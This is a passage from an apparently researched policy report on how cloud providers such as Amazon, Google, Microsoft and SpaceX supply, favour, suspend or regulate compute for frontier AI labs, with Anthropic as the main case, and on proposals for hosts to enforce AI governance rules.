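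Some suppliers have also promised to cover Anthropic's debts to others. Google guarantees $19 billion of Anthropic's lease payments to TeraWulf for a data centre in Kentucky. If Anthropic became insolvent, Google would pay the remaining rent or a termination fee.

Broadcom gave a different guarantee in October. With financing from Blackstone and several banks, a new company is buying $63 billion of Broadcom's chips and networking equipment to lease to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of the outstanding debt, Broadcom pays the difference. For example, if the debt were $10 billion and the equipment sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would pay $2.25 billion and the financiers would lose $2.75 billion. Broadcom's largest possible payment is about $43 billion, so it has a strong reason to help Anthropic avoid default.

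That gives Anthropic some power to renegotiate, even where its contracts don't let it leave. Corey Quinn, an economist at the cloud-spending firm Duckbill, is almost certain that Amazon and Anthropic will rewrite their ten-year agreement long before it ends. Amazon might accept lower payments to avoid an empty data centre and a fall in the value of its Anthropic shares. But it could ask for something in return, such as a longer contract or a promise to use more Trainium chips, and Anthropic would find it hard to refuse if it was already short of cash.

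## Conflicts of interest when a cloud provider hosts a rival

When a business buys Claude through its Amazon account, Amazon bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic pays part of that money back to Amazon for computing power. Amazon also owns Anthropic shares, which gain value when Claude sells well. But it has lost a chance to sell the customer one of its own Nova models. Amazon is therefore Anthropic's reseller, host, investor and competitor in a single sale. Google, which sells Gemini models, and Microsoft, which sells Copilot assistants, have the same four roles.

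Cloud partners brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to Bloomberg figures in the Hindustan Times. They also collect much of the money from customers, and at the end of 2025 they were responsible for 60 percent of the $909 million that customers still owed Anthropic, Reuters reports.

Microsoft invests in OpenAI, hosts its computing and competes with it. Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its 2024 annual report, when it was also OpenAI's largest investor and exclusive host. Google also competes with OpenAI, and in 2025 it began renting some cloud capacity to OpenAI. Google has no known stake in OpenAI, so it would not share the loss if OpenAI did badly.

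### What a host could do to a rival

A host could hurt a rival most by giving its own models new chips first when supply is short. Without breaking its contract, Amazon could deliver everything it has promised Anthropic, refuse to sell it additional capacity, and keep the newest Trainium chips for itself.

dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) cites reports, based on a leaked draft of Anthropic's filing, that the lab was struggling to get enough capacity because Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly saw it as a competitor. That account is third-hand, and the shortage has a simpler possible cause. Anthropic says in its public filing that the foundry TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand. It describes favouritism by the cloud companies as something that could happen.

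A host can also charge more for computing power or for selling the lab's models. Anthropic's fees to sales partners were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while its sales through the clouds came to about $7.8 billion. If the whole increase went to the cloud companies, they kept about 35 cents of every dollar of those sales, more than twice the 16 cents that Reuters calculated for 2025. They may have raised their rates, but some of the increase may have gone to other partners.

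The host has a cost advantage even if it never raises its prices. Anthropic spent at most about $15 on computing power to serve paying customers for every $100 of revenue in that half-year. To cover that $15 after a 16 percent fee, it has to charge about $18. A host that earns a 35 percent margin on computing power could run an equally demanding model of its own for about $10, and it pays no fee. It could therefore undercut Anthropic by more than 40 percent, not counting either company's research costs.

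Anthropic also warns that the cloud companies, which process sales of Claude, have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", and that this could influence how they allocate computing power and how hard they try to sell Claude. If a bank doubled its spending on Claude, Amazon would see the increase in the next bill and could offer the bank a discount on Nova. Anthropic does not report that this has happened.

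A cloud provider that hosts a rival's models decides how its store presents them. It can list its own models first, make one of them the default for new projects, or give them discounts that rival models do not get. Defaults probably matter most for small customers, because a company that expects to spend millions will usually test several models first.

The best-documented case of a cloud company putting rivals at a disadvantage concerns ordinary business software. *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the CMA found Microsoft charges customers more to use its software on Amazon's or Google's cloud than on its own. This makes similar treatment of AI labs more plausible, but it doesn't show that Microsoft has treated any lab this way.

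### What a host can see

How much a host can learn about a lab's work depends on where it looks and on how the lab protects its data.

| Where the host looks | What it can learn | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and invoices | Spending, growth and future plans | Contracts and internal rules |
| Sales through its store | Customers, prices and popular models | Contracts and internal rules |
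| Power draw and network traffic | When large jobs start, stop or fail | Very little |
| Stored files | Model parameters and training data | Encryption with keys that only the lab holds |
| The memory of running machines | Parameters, users' questions and the model's answers | Confidential computing |

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It works well for files on a disk or in transit between sites, but an ordinary processor has to unscramble the data before computing with it. An administrator who controls the machine's underlying software could then copy the data from memory. Cloud companies restrict this access and promise not to misuse it, but the lab has to trust them.

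Confidential computing protects data while it is being processed. The chip sets aside a protected area of memory that the host's software cannot read. Before the lab sends its model there, the chip signs a report of the software it is running with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The lab releases the key that decrypts its model only if the report matches the software it expects, so the model stays encrypted if the host has changed that software.

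This protection has to cover every chip in a cluster and the connections between them, which is much harder for a large training run than for a model running on a few chips. Researchers have also broken some versions of it by tampering with the hardware, and the host has physical access to the hardware. The lab also relies on the chip's manufacturer to vouch for the chip. For an Nvidia chip in Amazon's data centre, the manufacturer is at least a different company from the host. For a TPU in Google's cloud or a Trainium chip in Amazon's, the manufacturer is also the host, so the lab has to trust the company it wants protection from.

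Encryption can't hide how much computing power a lab buys, so the host can still guess when a new model is coming. A lab can hide some of its total use from each host by spreading its work over several.

### How Google and Microsoft divide their chips

Neither company publishes a full account of who gets its chips. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, so customers get a large share, but it is impossible to tell from an average whose requests have to wait during a shortage.

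Google has agreed to sell Anthropic at least $114.5 billion of services while competing with Claude, even though it is so short of capacity that it rents GPUs from SpaceX. This suggests that Google's main aim is not to hold Anthropic back, since it could have kept more of its TPUs for itself. However, Google could still give its own lab the newest chips or the earliest delivery dates, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

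Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in January 2026 that the company allocates new GPUs first to growing products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then to its research teams, and leaves the rest for Azure's cloud customers. Azure had grown by 39 percent in the latest quarter, and Hood said it would have grown by more than 40 percent if it had received all the GPUs that came into service over the previous two quarters.

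Her remarks are good evidence that a hyperscaler puts its own products ahead of its cloud customers when chips are scarce, but weaker evidence of hostility to rival labs, because Copilot relies heavily on OpenAI's models and also uses Anthropic's. A lab that has already reserved capacity is also in a better position than one asking for more.

### When restricting a rival would pay

A host that is also an investor gains from restricting a rival only if

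P > M + s · V · d

where P is the extra profit on its own models, M is the profit it gives up on the rival's compute, s is its stake in the rival, V is the rival's value, and d is the fraction by which that value falls.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic was about 9 percent in October, not counting its convertible notes. The stake was worth $126 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, the top of the range before the listing, so a 10 percent fall in Anthropic's valuation would cost Amazon $12.6 billion.

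The lost profit from selling computing power is smaller, about $4.9 billion if Amazon took back a quarter of Anthropic's computing power for five years and gave it to its own models. This estimate applies the 2025 operating margin of Amazon's cloud, about 35 percent, to a quarter of Anthropic's minimum payments, which average $11 billion a year. The cloud made an operating profit of $45.6 billion on sales of $128.7 billion that year, according to ITHome's *路透社：亚马逊 / 微软最赚钱的云业务在欧洲恐将列入“守门人”，面临最严监管*. Anthropic probably gets a discount, so the real figure may be lower.

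The table's last column shows how much extra profit Amazon would need from its own models in each of those five years, after computing costs, to break even.

| Case | Loss on the stake ($ billion) | Lost compute profit ($ billion) | Extra profit needed ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% stake, value falls by 10% | 12.6 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 9% stake, value falls by 30% | 37.8 | 4.9 | 8.5 |
| Shares held after the listing, at $83 each, 10% fall | 15.8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
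| The same, plus notes not yet converted | 28.6 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| No stake | 0 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

Anthropic sold shares in its IPO at $83 each, above the original price range, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Amazon's roughly 1.9 billion shares were worth about $158 billion at that price. Amazon's remaining notes could convert into about 1.5 billion more shares, so they would also lose value if Anthropic's share price fell.

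In the first case, Amazon would need about $10 billion in extra model sales a year at its usual margin. That is more than a quarter of Anthropic's $35 billion revenue in the 12 months to September 2026, according to thezvi. Amazon would struggle to win that much, because customers who became unhappy with Claude could go to OpenAI or Google. It would also lose some of the fees it earns on Claude, which the table leaves out. Restricting Anthropic therefore looks like a bad deal for Amazon at present.

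Amazon would have more reason to restrict Anthropic if its own models improved. Leaving aside the profit it would lose on compute, Amazon bears about 9 cents of every dollar of value that Anthropic loses, so it would gain overall if its own models captured more than 9 cents of that dollar. Google's stake in Anthropic is similar in size, but Gemini is a much stronger competitor than Amazon's models and could plausibly attract a larger share of Claude's customers. Google therefore has more to gain from restricting Anthropic than Amazon does. It has still more to gain from restricting OpenAI, in which it has no stake. Microsoft has an incentive not to restrict OpenAI, because it owns 27 percent of the company and would bear a large part of any loss.

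A longer time horizon also favours restriction, because the stake loses value only once, while a customer who switches may stay for decades. If the extra sales lasted 20 years, Amazon would need only about $1.6 billion of extra profit a year in the first case, even if it gave up the compute profit for the whole period. An executive who thinks the leading AI company will eventually dominate the market might accept a large loss now.

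An open breach of contract would cost Amazon much more. Anthropic can leave if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, which could cost Amazon about $39 billion, or 35 percent of the $110 billion minimum. Other labs would also hesitate to sign with Amazon. Amazon would risk much less by turning down a request for extra capacity or promoting its own models in its store. Neither would reduce the compute profit it already earns, and they might not noticeably affect Anthropic's share price. If a host favours its own models, it will probably do so in these ways, which are also the hardest to prove.

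The stake in Anthropic also creates a conflict between Amazon and its other cloud customers. When Anthropic and a lab in which Amazon has no stake want the same chips, Amazon has a reason to favour Anthropic. A smaller developer could therefore lose out even if Amazon had no models of its own.

### Firewalls, equal treatment and the right to switch

An internal firewall bars the staff who handle a tenant's orders and technical problems from sharing what they learn with the teams that build or sell the host's own models. This could stop a salesperson for Amazon's Nova models from looking up which banks buy Claude, especially if an outside auditor checks who has opened the records. A firewall cannot resolve a conflict over chips, because the executives who allocate them need to see requests from both the tenant and the host's own teams.

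A non-discrimination duty would require a host to offer a rival lab the same prices and delivery times as its own teams. Suppose Google's own lab and Anthropic both ask for 10,000 TPUs in the same month, and Google's lab gets them after 30 days while Anthropic waits 90. An auditor could ask Google to explain the difference. Google might have a good reason, such as Anthropic needing the chips in one building when Google's lab did not. Internal teams also pay no market price, so the auditor would have to decide what an equal price means.

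The duty could discourage construction, because a hyperscaler that must share every new cluster with its competitors has less reason to build one. A lab can get some of the same protection by contract, with fixed delivery dates and payments for delay, but only while it has enough bargaining power to insist on them.

Switching rights mostly address fees and technical barriers. Cloud companies have long charged egress fees for moving data out of their systems. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At an assumed fee of 9 cents a gigabyte, moving it would cost $180. Even moving 10,000 terabytes of training data would cost $900,000, which is trivial for a lab that spends billions on compute. Software tuned to the host's chips and the lack of spare capacity elsewhere are what make it hard for a lab to leave. Anthropic describes moving its work as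 "costly, time-consuming" and warns that the move could make its computing less efficient.

Making it easier to switch cloud providers would help the businesses that buy Claude more than it would help Anthropic. A bank that can move its data out of Amazon's cloud cheaply can also buy Claude directly or through Google, so Amazon has less power over the sale.

### The European and British proceedings

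The EU may soon impose some of these duties. Under its Digital Markets Act, it can designate a large platform as a gatekeeper, a company that businesses depend on to reach their customers. In June, the European Commission proposed designating Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, even though they fall below the law's usual numerical thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). One of its reasons was that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive in customers' choice of cloud.

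In late November, people with direct knowledge of the case expected a final decision within weeks, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. The Commission had not announced a decision by early December. If the Commission goes ahead, Amazon and Microsoft will have six months to comply.

Gatekeepers may not rank their own services above rivals' or use their business customers' non-public data to compete with them. Those rules would cover two of the risks Anthropic describes if the Commission applies them to the clouds' model stores. They do not clearly govern how a cloud company divides scarce chips. The Commission also plans extra conditions for the two clouds but has not published them.

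The British authority has so far relied on voluntary changes. In July 2025 its inquiry group found that Amazon and Microsoft each had up to 40 percent of the UK cloud market and that customers very rarely switched providers, according to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions*. The group recommended investigations that could have led to binding rules for both companies. In March 2026 the authority's board decided not to prioritise them, after the two companies agreed to reduce egress fees and make their clouds work better with other providers' clouds.

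After reviewing progress in October, the board concluded that AWS and Microsoft had cut switching fees but needed to do more (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). In November the authority began asking developers about two technical obstacles: the systems that control who can log in and the software that spreads work across machines.

On the same day in October, the CMA proposed to give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the regulator impose binding rules on the company there. The CMA wants to examine whether other AI companies can compete on equal terms with Copilot inside Microsoft's products. Its *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision. This case could matter more to OpenAI and Anthropic than the cloud review, because many office workers will use whichever assistant comes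 with their software.

None of these proceedings would impose new duties on Google's cloud. Regulators have concentrated on Amazon and Microsoft because they have larger shares of the cloud market. Microsoft has complained that regulators are ignoring Google's growth. Microsoft has an obvious interest in saying so, but Google's incentives support the complaint, because Google has the strongest in-house models of the three hosts and therefore the most to gain from holding a rival lab back.

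## How access to compute can be refused, suspended or withdrawn

A host can favour its own models without breaking a contract, but it can also refuse a lab or switch off machines the lab is already using. It may do so for commercial reasons, because the lab has broken the host's use policy, because the law requires it, or because officials have pressured it without issuing an order. The reason affects how much warning the lab gets and whether anyone outside the host reviews the decision.

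### Who decides, and what the customer can do

| Ground | Who decides | Notice | Appeal | Stored models and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial refusal | The host | None for a new order; the contract's notice period for an existing tenant | Rarely any, unless the host breaks its contract or competition law | The tenant can copy them before it leaves |
| Breach of a use policy | The host | Often none before a suspension | The host, then a court | The host usually keeps them for a time, but the tenant may be locked out |
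| Legal order or sanction | A government, though the host decides how broadly to read the order | Sometimes none | The government or a court | The host may need official permission to return them |
| Informal government pressure | The host, after hearing from officials | Depends on the reason the host gives | A court, if the customer can prove the pressure | Depends on the reason the host gives |

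A commercial refusal is the hardest kind to challenge. If a lab asks for 50,000 more chips and the host says it has none to spare, the lab keeps its existing machines but has no decision to appeal.

A host that objects to what a customer is doing can stop selling the customer's model, close some accounts, halt the running machines or block access to stored files. Suspension normally leaves the files in place, but the host usually deletes them a set period after the contract ends.

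Even a short suspension is serious for a lab if the host has its only copy of a model. Keeping a second copy of the model elsewhere is easy. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, a two-terabyte model takes less than three minutes to copy, but 10,000 terabytes of training data would take more than nine days. The lab also has to keep its encryption keys outside the host's systems, or it may be unable to open the second copy.

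### Customers that lost cloud services

Amazon suspended its hosting of the social network Parler in January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol. It gave Parler about a day's notice and cited posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, arguing that the contract entitled it to 30 days' notice and that Amazon had acted for political reasons and to help Twitter. Ten days later a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, because Amazon's terms appeared to allow an immediate suspension. Amazon had promised to preserve Parler's data and help move it, but the site was offline for about five weeks before it returned with another host.

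Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, in July 2025, just after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara said it lost email, Teams and access to its own data without warning, even though it had paid for its licences and EU sanctions did not apply in India. It went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The case shows that a customer's access can depend on how its provider interprets a sanction.

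The facts of another sanctions case are disputed. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court as a whole. It acknowledged that the sanctioned official had been disconnected but said it had been in contact with the court throughout.

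In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and in September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data within days of the first article, so the unit kept the data despite the suspension.

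Informal pressure is harder to document. In December 2010, Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks after Senator Joe Lieberman's staff contacted the company about the hosting. Amazon denied that this was the reason and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms. Outsiders cannot easily check such a denial, because a host that gives in to pressure can usually find a breach of its terms to cite.

These cases all involved ordinary cloud services such as websites, email and storage, although the Israeli unit also lost some AI tools. None involved training a frontier model. Leaving aside export controls on chips, no frontier lab is publicly known to have lost training compute on any of these grounds, though a refused order might never become public.

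### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

The closest case involving a frontier lab concerned access to its product, Claude, rather than to compute. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department demanded "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

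On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". The Defense Department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from the department's systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

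Hegseth's announcement had gone further than the formal order. He said that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so if he had enforced this literally, they would have had to give up either their military contracts or their contracts with Anthropic, including those for the chips it trains on. The formal order required them only to keep Claude out of their defence work. They could still rent chips to Anthropic and sell Claude to other customers. The terms of Google's and Amazon's largest contracts with Anthropic begin in April and May 2026, after the order.

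Anthropic went to two courts because the department had based its designation on two laws. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside the designation under one of them, which covers only sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

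The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. That designation was based on a 2018 procurement law that covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives did not matter. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's concern that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company for openly building safety restrictions into its product.

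The judges also disagreed with Anthropic about when it should have had a hearing. Hegseth had acted at once, citing an urgent national security interest. Anthropic argues that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The majority rejected the company's constitutional claim because the department had promptly explained its decision and given Anthropic a chance to contest it.

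The California judgment came 177 days after the formal finding, just before the 180-day period for removing Claude would have ended. The Washington ruling came a month later. A lab that lost its training compute for 177 days would lose enough time for nearly two 90-day training runs.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the California court's permanent injunction blocks one designation, but the other remains in force.

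The ruling could also affect cloud companies. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the court's reading of the law covers suppliers that might deny or limit functions the government considers necessary, whatever their motive. The same reasoning might apply to a cloud company that reserves the right to suspend military users for breaching its use policy, although the court did not consider such a case. The threat of a designation could therefore discourage cloud companies from suspending the government's access. Officials could also use that threat to press a cloud company to drop a lab without ordering it to.

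### Can SpaceX take its compute back if Claude causes harm?

When SpaceX agreed to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) called this a kill-switch clause, but noted that it was missing from the press release and might not be in the contract. Euronews (2026) could not confirm the clause.

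The only public evidence for the harm condition is Musk's statements, and later disclosures do not mention it. The passage on the contracts in SpaceX's share-sale filing, quoted by Willison (2026), mentions only that either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Press accounts of Anthropic's filing add that neither side can leave during initial periods, but they mention no harm condition. These are summaries, so the full contracts could still contain one.

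Musk also did not say what would count as harm or who would decide. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk would. That would let the head of a competing AI company judge Anthropic's conduct. If the contract contains no harm clause, SpaceX would need another right to suspend Anthropic at once, such as an ordinary use policy. Otherwise it would have to wait for the initial periods to end and then give 90 days' notice. After those periods, a harm clause would mainly let SpaceX avoid the notice period.

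Musk has also given a purely commercial reason for taking the machines back. NDTV (2026) reports that he wrote on 28 May that SpaceX would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" but might need the compute itself if supply became "super tight". In November an unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts, circulated on X, claimed that the contract would not continue past mid-2027. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Infobae found no report that either side had given notice. SpaceX has a strong financial reason to keep its largest customer while it can easily spare the chips.

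### How quickly a lab could move

A lab can add capacity quickly if another company has a finished data centre to spare, but it may wait years if it needs a new building. SpaceX promised Anthropic more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus 1 within a month, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). It could do so because the site was already running and SpaceXAI had moved its own training elsewhere.

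Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, but its contracts with SpaceX could end between April and June 2027, depending on when the initial periods expire. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's other commitments depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing or permits, or can still be terminated. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Most of this capacity will therefore probably arrive months after SpaceX could end its contracts.

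Short-term compute cost Anthropic $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute and infrastructure expense. Anthropic did not name the supplier, but it reportedly paid SpaceX almost exactly that amount. Short-term compute made up about 41 percent of the capacity Anthropic paid for if it cost 50 percent more per unit than long-term compute, or about 34 percent if it cost twice as much.

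Anthropic could probably lose that much and still serve its customers. If about two thirds of its compute spending still went on training, research and internal use, and Anthropic protected service for its paying and free users, the loss would cut its research compute by half to three fifths. It would then risk falling behind on the next model.

A training run in progress would be harder to move to another cluster than work for customers. Labs regularly save the state of the model during training, so a sudden shutdown destroys only the work since the last save. But suppose a lab loses its cluster on day 60 of the 90-day run on 161,000 H100s described earlier. If it could find only a quarter as many linked chips, the last 30 days of work would take 120 days. Moving to a different type of chip would add further delay.

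Having several suppliers gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller lab, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, but contracted capacity may not yet have power or permits. Being able to use different chips helps only if the other suppliers have some free. In a shortage, Anthropic would first replace the lost machines with chips from its own research. A smaller lab that rents everything from one host would have no such reserve and might have to stop serving customers altogether, losing the revenue it needs to rent from someone else.

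### Swift suspension or due process

A host sometimes needs to act within minutes. If an AI agent running in its data centre is breaking into other companies' computers, or a thief is copying a dangerous model, 30 days' notice would be too long. The host may also be the only party that can stop the machines if the lab has lost control of its own accounts. Even in slower cases, delay can make suspension pointless, as when the Israeli unit moved its data before Microsoft acted.

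But a host can be wrong or have other motives. Anthropic earned about $184 million a day in the third quarter, so a mistaken three-day suspension of all its services would put about $550 million of sales at risk. Businesses that rely on Claude would also lose access through no fault of their own. A host that competes with the lab might gain some of those customers, which is a good reason not to let it make the final decision alone. Court review alone is not enough either, since Parler was already offline when it got its answer after ten days.

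A contract could deal with these problems by separating an emergency stop from a lasting cut-off. It might let the host halt specific machines or accounts for 72 hours, as long as the host preserved the files and told the lab why. A longer suspension would need an independent arbitrator's approval. If the arbitrator found no good reason for the suspension, the host would pay for the lab's losses. The prospect of paying hundreds of millions of dollars would discourage abuse, but it could also make a host hesitate in a real emergency, so the contract would have to excuse honest mistakes.

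The lab should normally be able to get a copy of its model even if it loses access to the machines. An exception would make sense when the model itself is the danger, because the lab could otherwise restart it with another host. The arbitrator could then leave the model in storage, where nobody can run it, until a court or regulator decides. Sanctions are harder to fit into such an arrangement because a private contract cannot override them. The government would have to include time for an appeal, or permission to retrieve data, in the sanction itself.

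## Cloud providers as enforcers of AI safety rules

A cloud provider that can suspend a lab for its own reasons could also do so to enforce a government's rules. Governments already use private companies this way. Banks have to identify their customers, report suspicious payments and refuse some of them, and airlines check passengers' identities and turn some people away. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government give cloud companies similar duties towards customers who train very large AI models.

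The US government can't take back a chip or control its use once a company has exported it to China, but a cloud company can cut off a Chinese customer at any time. Egan and Heim therefore preferred monitored cloud access to a complete ban, which they expected to push Chinese companies towards other suppliers.

### Four roles for a host

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues widened the proposal to four roles. The last column of the table shows what they judged hosts could do at the time.

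| Role | What the host would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft | Good enough against opportunistic attackers, but not against well-funded experts |
| Record keeper | Keep data on customers and the compute they use | High, since hosts already collect most of it |
| Verifier | Check customers' identities and the size and type of their jobs | Likely for large jobs; impossible for details such as training data unless the host can see them |
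| Enforcer | Limit or cut off compute for customers who break the rules | High for whole accounts; impossible for a particular model unless the host can see code or data |

A record keeper only stores information and hands it over when the law requires, while a verifier compares what a customer claims with what its machines are doing. Heim and colleagues separate verification from enforcement because a government may want to stop a customer based on its own intelligence, and a violation the host discovers may call for a fine rather than a shutdown. The separation also lets a regulator use a host's records without letting the host decide the punishment, which matters when the host competes with the customer.

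### One training order under the scheme

Suppose a lab orders the training run described earlier, which performs 5 × 10^26 operations on 161,000 H100s over 90 days. Suppose also that the law sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (Executive Order 14110).

The host first establishes who the customer is. Egan and Heim's list includes proof of incorporation, the names of directors, a summary of what the compute is for, and the identity of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company or has substantial control over it. The host checks these details against official registries and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American technology. When the source of the customer's money is unclear, the host can demand an explanation and refuse the order if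 it doesn't get one.

Next, the host estimates the size of the job by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the rental. At full 16-bit speed, these chips could perform about 1.25 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. At 40 percent of that speed, they would perform 5 × 10^26, five times the threshold. So the host knows before the run starts that the order is large enough to cross the threshold. Labs usually have to negotiate an order of this size with a sales team anyway.

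A customer who keeps adding machines is harder to identify in advance, so Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. In this example, the run would trigger the warnings after about 9 and 14 days and reach the threshold after 18. A customer who still hadn't passed the identity check by then would lose access.

The host then reports the run to the regulator, if the law requires it for runs of this size. The lab would file its own report, and the regulator could compare the two. If the reports differ, the lab may have an innocent explanation, such as having used the chips for several smaller models.

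The law could also make access to computing power depend on safety conditions, such as secure storage for the model or government approval of the training run. The cloud provider would only need to see proof that the lab had met these conditions. It wouldn't have to judge whether the model was safe, a task in which cloud companies have no particular expertise.

If the proof is missing, the host refuses the order. If the problem appears during the run, the host can slow the job, take away some of the chips, stop the job or close the account. For instance, if the lab had approval for only 10^26 operations, the host would pause the run on day 18 until the lab got a new approval.

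Checks like these are expensive in banking. Egan and Heim put the annual cost of complying with financial crime rules at $40.7 billion in the United States alone. A compute scheme should cost far less because it would cover only a handful of customers, but Heim and colleagues warn that even a modest burden could favour hyperscalers over smaller hosts.

### What a host can infer about a job

| Signal | What it can reveal | How a customer could disguise it |
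|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | The largest job the customer could have run | Very hard, because the host bills for them |
| Power draw | When the chips are busy, and sometimes whether they are training a model or running one | By changing the job, at a substantial cost in efficiency |
| Traffic between servers | Which machines are working on the same job | By changing how the job is divided, which could also be costly |
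| Traffic to other sites | Whether the machines are serving users or exchanging results with another cluster | By delaying or masking the exchanges |
| Activity of each chip's processing units and memory | A closer estimate of the job's size and type | By using the chip less efficiently |

A large training run is fairly distinctive because tens of thousands of chips work at a nearly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. The cloud provider can see this without opening the customer's files. In interviews with Heim and colleagues, six cloud companies said that providers often already collect such data to improve their services.

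The number of chips needed for a given run is uncertain. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days if the chips reach 34 percent of their peak speed. At the 16-bit speed used above, about 38,000 would be enough. A rule that required reports only for orders of 60,000 chips or more would therefore miss some of the runs it was meant to catch.

A frontier lab's total computing use is weak evidence that it has carried out a training run above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could perform that many operations in about two and a half days, so the lab's total use would pass the threshold more than a hundred times a year even without a large training run. The cloud provider has to work out how much of the total went into a single run.

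Software can help cloud providers identify what kinds of jobs their customers are running. Researchers trained classifiers on data from more than 3,000 jobs in the MIT Supercloud Dataset and distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. Others have classified jobs from power draw alone. But the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, so the software would probably be less accurate in a commercial data centre.

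Even a 5 percent error rate could make most alarms false. Suppose a host runs 1,000 large jobs a year and 10 of them are training runs that it should report. A classifier that gets 5 percent of each group wrong would catch nine or ten of those runs, but it would also flag about 50 other jobs, so five of every six alarms would be false. An alarm therefore justifies questioning the customer but not switching off its machines.

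A host also can't tell from these signals what data a lab is using, whether the lab has run its safety tests or what the finished model will be able to do. A run on biological data may draw the same power as a run on ordinary text. Confidential computing could eventually let a lab prove some of these facts without showing the host its data, though such proofs were still at the research stage in 2024. Someone would still have to test the model to find out what it can do. Size is also an imperfect guide to danger, and Egan and Heim accept that some small, specialised models could help people develop chemical or biological weapons.

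### What the law requires of hosts now

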